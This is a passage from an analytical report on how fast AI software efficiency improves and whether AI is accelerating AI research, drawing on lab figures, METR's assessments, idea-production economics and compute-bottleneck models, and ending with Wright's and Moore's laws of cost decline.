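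The two explanations partly concern different measurements. The 22,000× estimate is based on how well models predict ordinary text. Training on mathematics exercises barely improves that, but it greatly improves scores on a mathematics benchmark. Scale dependence is therefore a better candidate for explaining this older estimate, and better data for explaining the estimates of faster progress that use benchmark scores.

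### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes tried to fit these pieces together. He is an AI safety researcher with no experience of training language models, and he says he wrote quickly, so his figures are informed guesses. He divides software progress into five kinds:

- **Core learning methods.** Apart from the Transformer and the correction of Kaplan's rule, he puts the total gain since 2018 at under 10×, or about 30 per cent a year. Mixture-of-experts designs contribute perhaps 3×.
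- **Longer inputs.** Cheaper forms of attention let models handle much more text at once. He considers this very important but has no number for it.
- **Optimizations for particular hardware.** These can make an early, careless program many times faster, but they have a ceiling, since no program can use more than 100 per cent of a chip.
- **Better data,** including distillation.
- **New abilities,** such as reasoning at length or handling images, which he does not try to express as efficiency.

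Byrnes's readers mainly objected that the MIT team had tested only a handful of innovations, while recent models from DeepSeek and others use dozens more. A co-author replied that the paper covers only the period up to mid-2023, like the estimate it tries to explain. Byrnes added a factor of 2 for innovations the paper had missed, but some of the newest may each provide that much. One commenter credited Muon, a recent rule for adjusting parameters, with about 2×.

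As a check, Byrnes applied his categories to nanochat, a small open-source model that Andrej Karpathy trained to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy put the cost at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a fall of roughly 600×. Byrnes suggested the following split.

| Source | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
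| Core learning methods | 5× | 25% |
| Optimizations for particular hardware | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, the 30 per cent annual improvement in compute per dollar. Byrnes chose the others to be plausible and to multiply to 600. The 2.5× for optimizations may be too high. A commenter found published utilization figures of 30 per cent on a single chip in 2019 and about 40 per cent on 16,000 chips in 2024, so most of the optimization work kept larger groups of chips from slowing each other down. If optimizations contributed only 1.5×, data or learning methods must have contributed more. Since nanochat is public and a training run costs $73, anyone could test the data figure by retraining nanochat on text like GPT-2's.

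## What researchers and laboratories report

The AI Impacts agenda also proposed interviewing AI researchers about hardware and software. People inside laboratories know about failed experiments, unreleased models and real compute budgets, so they may be able to answer questions that public records leave open.

### Asking researchers to imagine a different past

AI Impacts' surveys asked how much less AI would have progressed if hardware prices had fallen more slowly, or if there had been less research effort, data or algorithmic progress. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 738 respondents, all of whom had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It repeated almost all of the questions from the 2016 survey, so the two years are comparable. The 2023 survey recruited from six publication venues and had about four times as many participants,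 so a change in the answers after 2022 could reflect a different group of people.

Answers to such questions are hard to compare with the accounts of effective compute. In those accounts, better and cheaper chips contribute about a tenth of recent growth, so halving their contribution on a logarithmic scale would reduce progress by only about 5 per cent. A researcher might reasonably give a much higher figure, because with more expensive chips laboratories would have run fewer experiments and perhaps found fewer good methods. Another might assume that laboratories would have spent more. The two could give very different answers even if they agreed on what chips actually contributed.

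Respondents also have to decide what "progress" means. In a survey on how AI might speed up AI research, METR (2025) defined it as growth in effective compute. This definition still requires deciding when two very different models perform equally well, and METR left that judgement to an imaginary panel of experts.

The wording of survey questions can also affect the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods explains that test respondents thought aloud while answering, which helped to improve the questions. Even so, earlier surveys found that answers changed with apparently unimportant differences in framing. Researchers looking back on a decade also know which ideas worked, which may make those ideas seem more inevitable than they were and the hardware behind them seem less important than it was.

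### Amodei's fourfold guess

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that progress from new methods was "maybe ~4x/year". He started from a 2020 paper by his team that gave about 1.68× a year, the same rate as in Hernandez and Brown's comparison with AlexNet, and thought progress had probably become much faster since then. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes's attempt to break down software progress, quotes the passage at length.

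He also said that laboratories find many small improvements worth about 1.2×, some worth 2×, and a few worth 10×. One 2× improvement and four 1.2× improvements would multiply to about 4× only if they did not overlap, and the MIT experiments found that such gains can overlap a great deal.

Amodei's guess of 4× may include gains from hardware as well as software. He said that new generations of hardware have the same effect as better methods, and noted that the 2020 estimate left hardware out. If cheaper compute accounts for a factor of 1.3 in his guess, software contributes about 3.1×, close to the statistical estimate for language models.

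Byrnes thinks Amodei's guess of 4× a year involves double counting. Suppose a laboratory buys more chips, its utilization falls from 60 to 40 per cent because the chips wait for each other, and its engineers bring it back to 60. The engineers' 1.5× improvement is real, but anyone who already counts the extra chips at 60 per cent utilization would count that improvement twice. Byrnes also objects that 4× a year for seven years comes to about 16,000×, which he finds absurd. That seems too harsh, since Amodei said the rate had risen. If it climbed steadily from 1.68× to 4× over seven years, the total would be about 800×. Byrnes considered slower progress in earlier years but still put Amodei's implied total at 3,000× or more.

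### From Anthropic's code to its progress

By 2026 laboratories were also publishing figures on how much AI contributed to their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show this contribution and that measuring it requires evidence from inside companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. According to gentic.news, the median respondent in a March poll of 130 research staff estimated a fourfold increase in output with the model Claude Mythos Preview. In April, however, Anthropic said that AI's effect on the overall pace of its progress was "well short of" a doubling.

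These figures are less contradictory than they look. In a post that gives only his own view, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. With a Cobb-Douglas function,

increase in output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, their output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8×.

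Kwa found that how easily code can replace other work makes little difference to the estimate, which stays between about 2.75× and 2.91× across a wide range of cases. If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less time coding as coding gets faster, so they could write eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding over 20 times as productive. That would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they code for most of the day, and a fivefold gain per hour is enough to write that much.

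The share of time spent coding matters far more. Kwa used 50 per cent, which is roughly what people he asked found reasonable. If the share were a third, eight times as much code would double output, and at 70 per cent it would more than quadruple it.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2×. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, and Kwa gives the example of redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. His central estimate is 2.5×.

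Estimating progress from researchers' output requires another assumption, because research also needs compute. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress by raising researchers' productivity would take roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, suggesting that a much smaller gain would be enough. The last column of the table assumes that a given percentage rise in researchers' speed always has the same percentage effect on progress.

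| Source of the conversion | Researcher speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if researchers work 4× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40× | 1.3× |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research understands its model | About 8× | 1.6× |
| Redwood Research | About 5× | 1.8× |
| Formula used by Kwa | 3.5× | 2.1× |

Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since "productivity" in a staff poll need not mean how fast a researcher works. Even if everyone accepted the fourfold figure, it would be compatible with either a modest acceleration or more than a doubling.

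The fourfold figure itself is doubtful. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, although it had actually made them about 20 per cent slower. Partly for this reason, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and framing.

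A new trial would not easily settle the matter. METR (2026) found that more developers now refuse to do half of their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those it surveyed kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore misses some of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most.

### The R&D Automation Index

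In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much R&D work AI does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as one of three measurements for the public, along with measurements of the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

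According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. If the rating model or its instructions changed during those six months, that could account for some of the rise.

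Even a perfect index would be a poor measure of research speed. If the 26 per cent is a share of the time people used to spend, Claude's part now takes no time, and everything else takes as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The true figure would be higher if Claude also speeds up the work it does not lead, and lower if much of the work it leads is work nobody would otherwise have done.

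### OpenAI's research intern

Earlier that month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results.

Most of the supporting figures measure how much researchers use AI. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent can spend those hours on a failed attempt, so this figure measures input rather than output.

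OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of researchers' requests and found that the success rate generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and these tasks are shorter than the longest ones in the definition of an intern. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly.

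OpenAI's account also includes something like a natural experiment. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the freed capacity went to other models. This shift, which only an insider could have seen, shows how easily a laboratory can redirect compute. OpenAI did not publish how the shift affected the pace of research, which would have been much more useful for separating the inputs.

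The companies' interests could bias these reports in either direction. Both sell the tools whose benefits they describe, which is a reason to overstate those benefits. But Anthropic treats a doubling of its pace of progress as a threshold in assessing risk, which is a reason to report less acceleration. Leaders at both companies were also calling for slower development, and evidence of rapid acceleration supports their case. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published such a call at the same time as the company's figures (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

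### Public code as an outside check

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a public code repository, so outsiders can examine some of the company's work. In July 2026 Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa published an analysis of the repository for Epoch AI. They had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each accepted change, and took the middle estimate. They then added up the hours for each day on which any of 41 core contributors worked.

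| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of work | At least 24 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so the last column suggests that some contributors had help. The figure in that column rose fourfold from the first quarter but about twelvefold from the second, and the first quarter covers only 101 contributor-days. Its level is also uncertain, because the highest of the three estimates for a typical change was 2.5 times the lowest. The method also divides each change's hours among the days on which its author recorded progress, so work done on a quiet day can be counted on a busy one.

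Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler. Faster work on Codex is consistent with OpenAI's account of its engineers. But Codex is a product, so this is only weak evidence about how quickly the company finds better training methods.

### METR's assessment from inside Anthropic

The most direct attempt to measure progress instead of activity came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators had a high level of access to the company, including, according to a summary on the website Globaia, internal data, staff interviews and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October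 2025, though 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

AI alone would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. Kwa's formula gives almost exactly the same figure for a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output, but both estimates are so uncertain that the match may be a coincidence. The figure is also compatible with Anthropic's statement in April, since six months had passed.

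Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR notes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If training compute did not grow faster, the extra progress must have come from software in the broad sense. At the rates used earlier, effective compute grows 15× a year, 5× from compute and 3× from software. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growth of 15², or 225×, a year. With compute still supplying 5×, software would have to supply 45×. Even a pace 1.3 times as fast would require about 7× from software. A general efficiency gain of 45× a year is hard to believe, but some of the acceleration may not carry over to other abilities, because METR's result concerns well-specified tasks, which laboratories can train models for specifically.

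## Whether growing hardware drives software progress

METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up without faster growth in training compute. Software progress may still depend on hardware, because laboratories use much more compute to try out ideas than to train the models they release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. If software progress depends on those experiments, part of the progress attributed to software is an indirect effect of cheaper chips and bigger budgets. AI Impacts raised this possibility in the third question of its agenda.

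### Three possible links

More compute most obviously drives software progress by allowing more experiments. A researcher who can test 20 ideas a week instead of two will find the good ones sooner, even if those ideas would all have worked on older machines.

More compute can also make a method worthwhile for the first time. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute in the MIT experiments, and chess programs with large neural networks would have been of little use on a 1990s PC. Forethought adds that such methods become easier to discover as compute grows. Badly chosen settings can easily hide a small gain, but if a method could be 1,000 times as efficient, even a clumsy first version might be 100 times as efficient.

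Finally, the prospect of more compute affects what researchers look for. A laboratory that expects ten times as many chips in two years wants methods that work well at that scale and has little reason to perfect training on a single chip.

These links predict different outcomes if compute stops growing.

| Link | What happens if compute stops growing |
|---|---|
| More experiments | The number of experiments levels off. Progress slows, by an amount that depends on how well extra researchers can replace extra experiments. |
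| Methods that need large scale | Known methods stop gaining ground on older ones, and fewer new ones become worthwhile. Progress slows sharply. |
| Research aimed at large scale | Progress slows at first, then partly recovers as researchers turn to methods that suit the compute they have. |

Forethought used an earlier version of the MIT results to estimate the effect of methods that need large scale. Software became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 when measured along the actual growth in training runs, but only 155 times as efficient at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed scale, the compute needed for a given error would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, so a field that already had Transformers would have progressed much more slowly still.

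This suggests that software would improve slowly if compute stopped growing today, but Forethought also sees a reason to doubt that forecast. If each scale has its own set of useful methods, the number available at past scales is weak evidence of how many remain to be found at 10²⁷ or 10³² FLOP.

### Why hardware and software improve at similar rates

Hardware and software have improved at roughly similar rates in several fields. Grace put the gains from algorithms at 50 to 100 per cent of those from hardware, and later studies of SAT and planning software also found contributions of similar size. Hardware progress could be driving software progress, but there are other explanations. Rising demand for computing funds research on both. People also tend to work on whatever is holding them back, so researchers with fast machines and poor programs have a strong reason to improve the programs.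 Faster machines also allow people to work on bigger problems, which may contribute, as in Sherry and Thompson's textbook sample.

Scale-dependent methods could even produce identical rates. The usual accounts assume that

capability = A × T

where A is software efficiency and T is training compute. As an extreme alternative, Cunningham and colleagues consider

capability = min(A, T) × T

so that better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to take advantage of them. Suppose A is 1,000 and T is 100, in arbitrary units. Capability is then 100 × 100, or 10,000. A researcher who divides capability by compute, as the usual accounts do, would put software efficiency at 100. If T doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000 and measured software efficiency doubles to 200. Software appears to improve exactly as fast as compute grows, although nobody has invented anything. If T stays at 100,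 on the other hand, no new algorithm can raise capability above 10,000.

The evidence does not fit this extreme case. Training compute for language models has grown about 5× a year, while software efficiency has grown about 3×. Bixby saw little progress in linear programming after 2004, although computers kept improving. Stockfish is also a counterexample, because its newer version saved about as much compute at the old level of play as at the new one. Similar rates in a handful of fields are therefore weak evidence that hardware drives software progress.

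Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected compute to grow. If chips had always been scarce, researchers would have had no reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might instead look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The past importance of scale-dependent methods therefore does not prove that software progress needs growing compute, though redirecting research would probably take time.

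### The production function for ideas

Economists have a standard formula for how research effort turns into progress, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software, among other things:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is software efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 per cent, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate that the same effort produces by 29 per cent.

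The ratio λ / β is called the returns to research. If the returns are 2, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency twice. If AI takes over the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if returns are above 1, because each improvement adds more than enough researchers to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and slows down if they are below 1.

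In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how much growth each researcher produces. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35 per cent a year for nearly half a century, but keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chip-making has therefore fallen by about 6.8 per cent a year. It has also fallen by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and it has declined in more than 85 per cent of the firms they examined.

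Bloom and colleagues measured research effort across the American economy by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the earnings of college graduates, so that higher pay would not count as more research. Effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while productivity growth declined somewhat, so research productivity fell 41-fold. Clancy reviewed the debate that followed in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and found considerable consensus about what the data show.

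However, the returns can be well above 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find. Chip density grew by 35 per cent a year and research effort by 6.8 per cent, and dividing the first by the second gives returns of about 5. In the American economy, productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year and research effort by 4.3 per cent, which gives returns of about 0.3. The returns also depend on the unit of progress. If Bloom and colleagues had measured the width of transistors instead of the number that fit on a chip, the returns would have been half as large, because halving the width fits four times as many transistors into the same area.

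### Estimating the returns to software research

The simplest of the four methods that Erdil and colleagues describe estimates returns to research effort by dividing the growth of output by the growth of effort. For AI, the result depends heavily on whose effort is counted. If software efficiency and research effort at the leading laboratories both triple each year, the returns are 1. If the relevant effort is the whole field's, and it grows only 1.5× a year, the returns are 2.7. Narrow measures of effort often grow faster because they start from a smaller base, but they omit the work behind ideas that laboratories take from elsewhere.

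A count of researchers also leaves out the compute used for experiments. If that compute grew faster than the number of researchers and contributed to progress, the estimate would attribute some of hardware's effect to researchers, and so overstate how much progress extra AI researchers could make on a fixed stock of chips.

The other methods are regression, maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable) and Bayesian estimation, which adds prior beliefs when data are scarce. They make better use of detailed records but need realistic assumptions about random variation. For example, Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. A model that allows only small random changes could give badly wrong estimates when the data include such a jump.

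Better statistical methods may not help much when the data contain so little information. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of research effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Nobody seriously believes that assumption, but data that cannot rule it out also cannot give a precise estimate of the returns to research effort.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

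Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, modelled research effort as a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function of labour and research compute, and tried to estimate the elasticity, σ. σ is the percentage by which a laboratory increases compute per researcher when compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

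Suppose AI could do all of a researcher's work but the amount of research compute stayed fixed. If σ is above 1, extra AI researchers can substitute for extra compute, and progress accelerates if the returns exceed 1. If σ is 1, the returns must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research effort for progress to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would put this threshold at 3. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling set by compute. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

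They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. These combine staff numbers, wages from company accounts and job listings, rental prices for chips, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they applied a ratio from a news report to every company and year. According to the report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024.

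In the baseline version, σ is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. When the price of compute halves relative to wages, laboratories use about six times as much compute per researcher. But researchers may need to test ideas in training runs nearly as large as those of the largest models, and those runs keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated an alternative version that measures research compute by the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run. In this version, σ is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make researchers and frontier experiments almost perfect complements.

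An example with invented numbers shows why the results conflict. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, each researcher uses six times as much compute, and the largest training run becomes 12 times as big. Spending on research compute per researcher then triples. In the baseline version, compute became cheaper and laboratories shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it could replace labour, so σ is 2.6. The alternative version measures compute in frontier-sized experiments, which now cost six times as much, and each researcher can run only half as many. Laboratories are spending a larger share of their money on something that became more expensive, which suggests that they could not easily do without it, and σ is 0.4.

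The fixed ratio of research to training compute is a particular problem for the frontier-experiments version because it means the number of frontier-sized experiments each company can run never changes. Once the regression holds training compute constant, research compute is constant too, so σ depends only on whether staff numbers responded to prices. A value near zero could reflect slow hiring or poor wage data instead of a real need for experiments. The ratio is also uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, rather than a third as much. A different but constant ratio would not affect either version's estimate, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort both.

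Whitfill and Wu note that the baseline version has better data. However, adding training compute to the regression reversed the conclusion, when it should not have changed the estimate if the baseline described research correctly. Neither result is a good basis for a forecast.

### Experiments and chip shortages

Experiments inside laboratories could answer the question more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of researcher time and compute, so that the most promising projects don't get more of both. If doubling either input alone achieved almost nothing but doubling both doubled progress, researchers and compute would be strong complements. Such a trial would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI agents in place of human teams, or asking managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

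Another useful experiment would test whether the methods that work best in small training runs also work best in large ones. If researchers can reliably predict the results of large runs from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute, and a shortage of chips matters much less. But only a few companies could afford to check such predictions at frontier scale.

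The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which provides a natural experiment on whether scarcity leads to better software. If it does, Chinese developers should get more out of each unit of compute than their American rivals. But in the statistical comparison by Mertens and colleagues, DeepSeek was far less efficient than Nvidia and Microsoft. The comparison shows no sign of an unusual advantage from scarcity, though differences in data and distillation could easily hide one.

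An efficient developer with few chips would not show that software can advance without growing compute, because it could have copied methods that others discovered with large experiments, or trained its model on the outputs of a larger one. It would be better to check which new methods such developers discovered themselves. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that Chinese companies use most of their research and development compute for experiments, as OpenAI does, so chip shortages have apparently not led them to give up experiments in favour of final training runs.

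### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues follow a feedback loop in which better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research leads to better software. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in compute, human researchers or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens when

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software on capability > 1

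They set the returns to 1, assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm. The condition therefore holds if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

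For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when coding agents were new and had no clear effect on productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold.

The true figure for that period could be considerably lower than 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it comes from a different model than the 16 points. The fourfold gain also covers only the work that people do. If that work accounts for a third of research effort and everything else stays the same, making it four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent a point. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over more than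 a year, and recent models may have added more per point than earlier ones.

The threshold is uncertain too. If software efficiency grew 10× a year, as Ho estimated in his review, the returns to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9 per cent. But high estimates of software progress tend to go with low estimates of what compute adds to capability, which would raise the threshold. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it is too rough to establish that the feedback loop is still too weak.

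*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives more weight to the possibility that progress could accelerate without more compute. This happens in 49 per cent of its simulations, which hold compute and human labour fixed. But the model only includes the compute used to run AI researchers. The need for compute to run experiments and train new AI models, which it leaves out, could prevent an acceleration in some of these cases.

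An acceleration could also end quickly if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training requires two steps that each use one unit of compute, and AI reduces one of them to 0.01 units. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so a 100-fold improvement in one step only about doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such short accelerations "growth spurts". They also consider that AI might get rapidly better at optimizing algorithms but not at other useful work. In reality, compute would also grow rather than stay fixed, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips.

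### What laboratories could publish

Companies already have many of the missing numbers in their records. The table gives the main items from Cunningham and colleagues' list of data that laboratories could measure and share.

| Quantity | What is public | What laboratories could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | Estimates from about 3× to 10× a year | Training compute for models since 2024, and efficiency at several scales |
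| Research staff | Total staff at leading laboratories grew 2× to 3× a year | Numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately |
| Experiment compute | Estimates for a few companies | Spending by research area over time |
| Compute for running AI on research | Almost nothing | Spending by research area over time |
| Total research spending | Estimates for several companies, but not over time | Yearly totals, with an index of input prices |
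| AI's contribution to research | Staff surveys, code counts and benchmarks | Randomized trials of more capable models, and results on real training problems |

The largest gap in the evidence is how much compute is used to run AI on research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the share. Growth from 0.01 to 1 per cent would hardly affect total research effort, while growth from 0.3 to 30 per cent would change it greatly.

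If a laboratory's budget triples while wages rise and compute gets cheaper, the budget alone does not show how much more research the laboratory is buying. Adjusting total spending with the price index would give the growth in research effort, and therefore a better estimate of the returns to research.

### Too many researchers at once

All these models assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this cannot be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to design, build and test improvements, often one after another.

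AI research has the same problem. If an experiment takes a week and each new experiment depends on the results of the last, only 52 rounds fit in a year. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. A million AI researchers would also have to combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one model can share code and results easily, which may allow a large one-time improvement over human teams. But they tend to make the same mistakes, so many copies may add less than the same number of people who think differently from one another.

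Trammell therefore proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work together. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts still hold. If it improves more slowly than the supply grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. So historical returns above 1 are not enough to predict a runaway acceleration, though returns below 1 are still evidence against it.

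An early result with AI agents suggests that returns can diminish quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which an agent tried to speed up NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress almost stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agent's result comes from a single run, and it shows the effect of an agent spending more, not of more agents working at the same time.

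Trammell suggests testing that directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as NanoGPT, for a fixed period. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Every group would have to start from the same version of the program. Otherwise, later groups would make less progress because earlier ones had already found the easy improvements.

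## How progress in other technologies was measured and forecast

The question of whether software would keep improving without more compute resembles an older one about manufacturing. Many products have become steadily cheaper over decades, and economists disagree about whether rising production caused this or costs would have fallen anyway. They have records for dozens of technologies, so they can test how well each explanation would have predicted past costs.

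### Output or time

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft, proposed that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative output (the total number ever made) doubles. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of output.

Wright's law: cost = B × (cumulative output)^(−w)

Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−m × t)

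Here t is time in years, B is a constant that differs between the two formulas, and w and m determine the rate of progress. People usually explain Wright's law as learning by doing, meaning that workers and engineers get better at making something as they make more of it. Under Moore's law, progress doesn't depend on decisions about production.

Suppose the cumulative output of a device has doubled every two years, and each doubling has cut its cost by 20 per cent. The cost has therefore also fallen by 10.6 per cent a year, so the record perfectly fits both Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative output, and Moore's law, which relates cost to time. Their forecasts will differ only if output departs from its trend.

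| Output over the next ten years | Cost under Wright's law | Cost under Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative output keeps doubling every two years | $33 | $33 |
| Cumulative output doubles every year | $11 | $33 |
| Factories make a constant 350 units a year | $62 | $33 |

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Wright's law and Moore's law are equivalent, with w = m / g, when cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate g. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that output grew roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies it studied, and that the values of w closely matched m / g. The database had too few technologies with non-exponential output growth to distinguish between the two laws.

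Records of AI models have the same problem, because training compute has grown steadily too. If compute grows 5× a year and software efficiency 3×, the record fits two rules equally well, one in which software improves 3× every year and one in which it improves 1.6× with every doubling of the compute used so far. If compute growth slowed to 2× a year, the first rule would still give 3× a year, but the second would eventually give only 1.6×. A few years of much slower compute growth would help distinguish the two rules more than data on another hundred models from the years of fast growth.

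### How far forecasts go wrong

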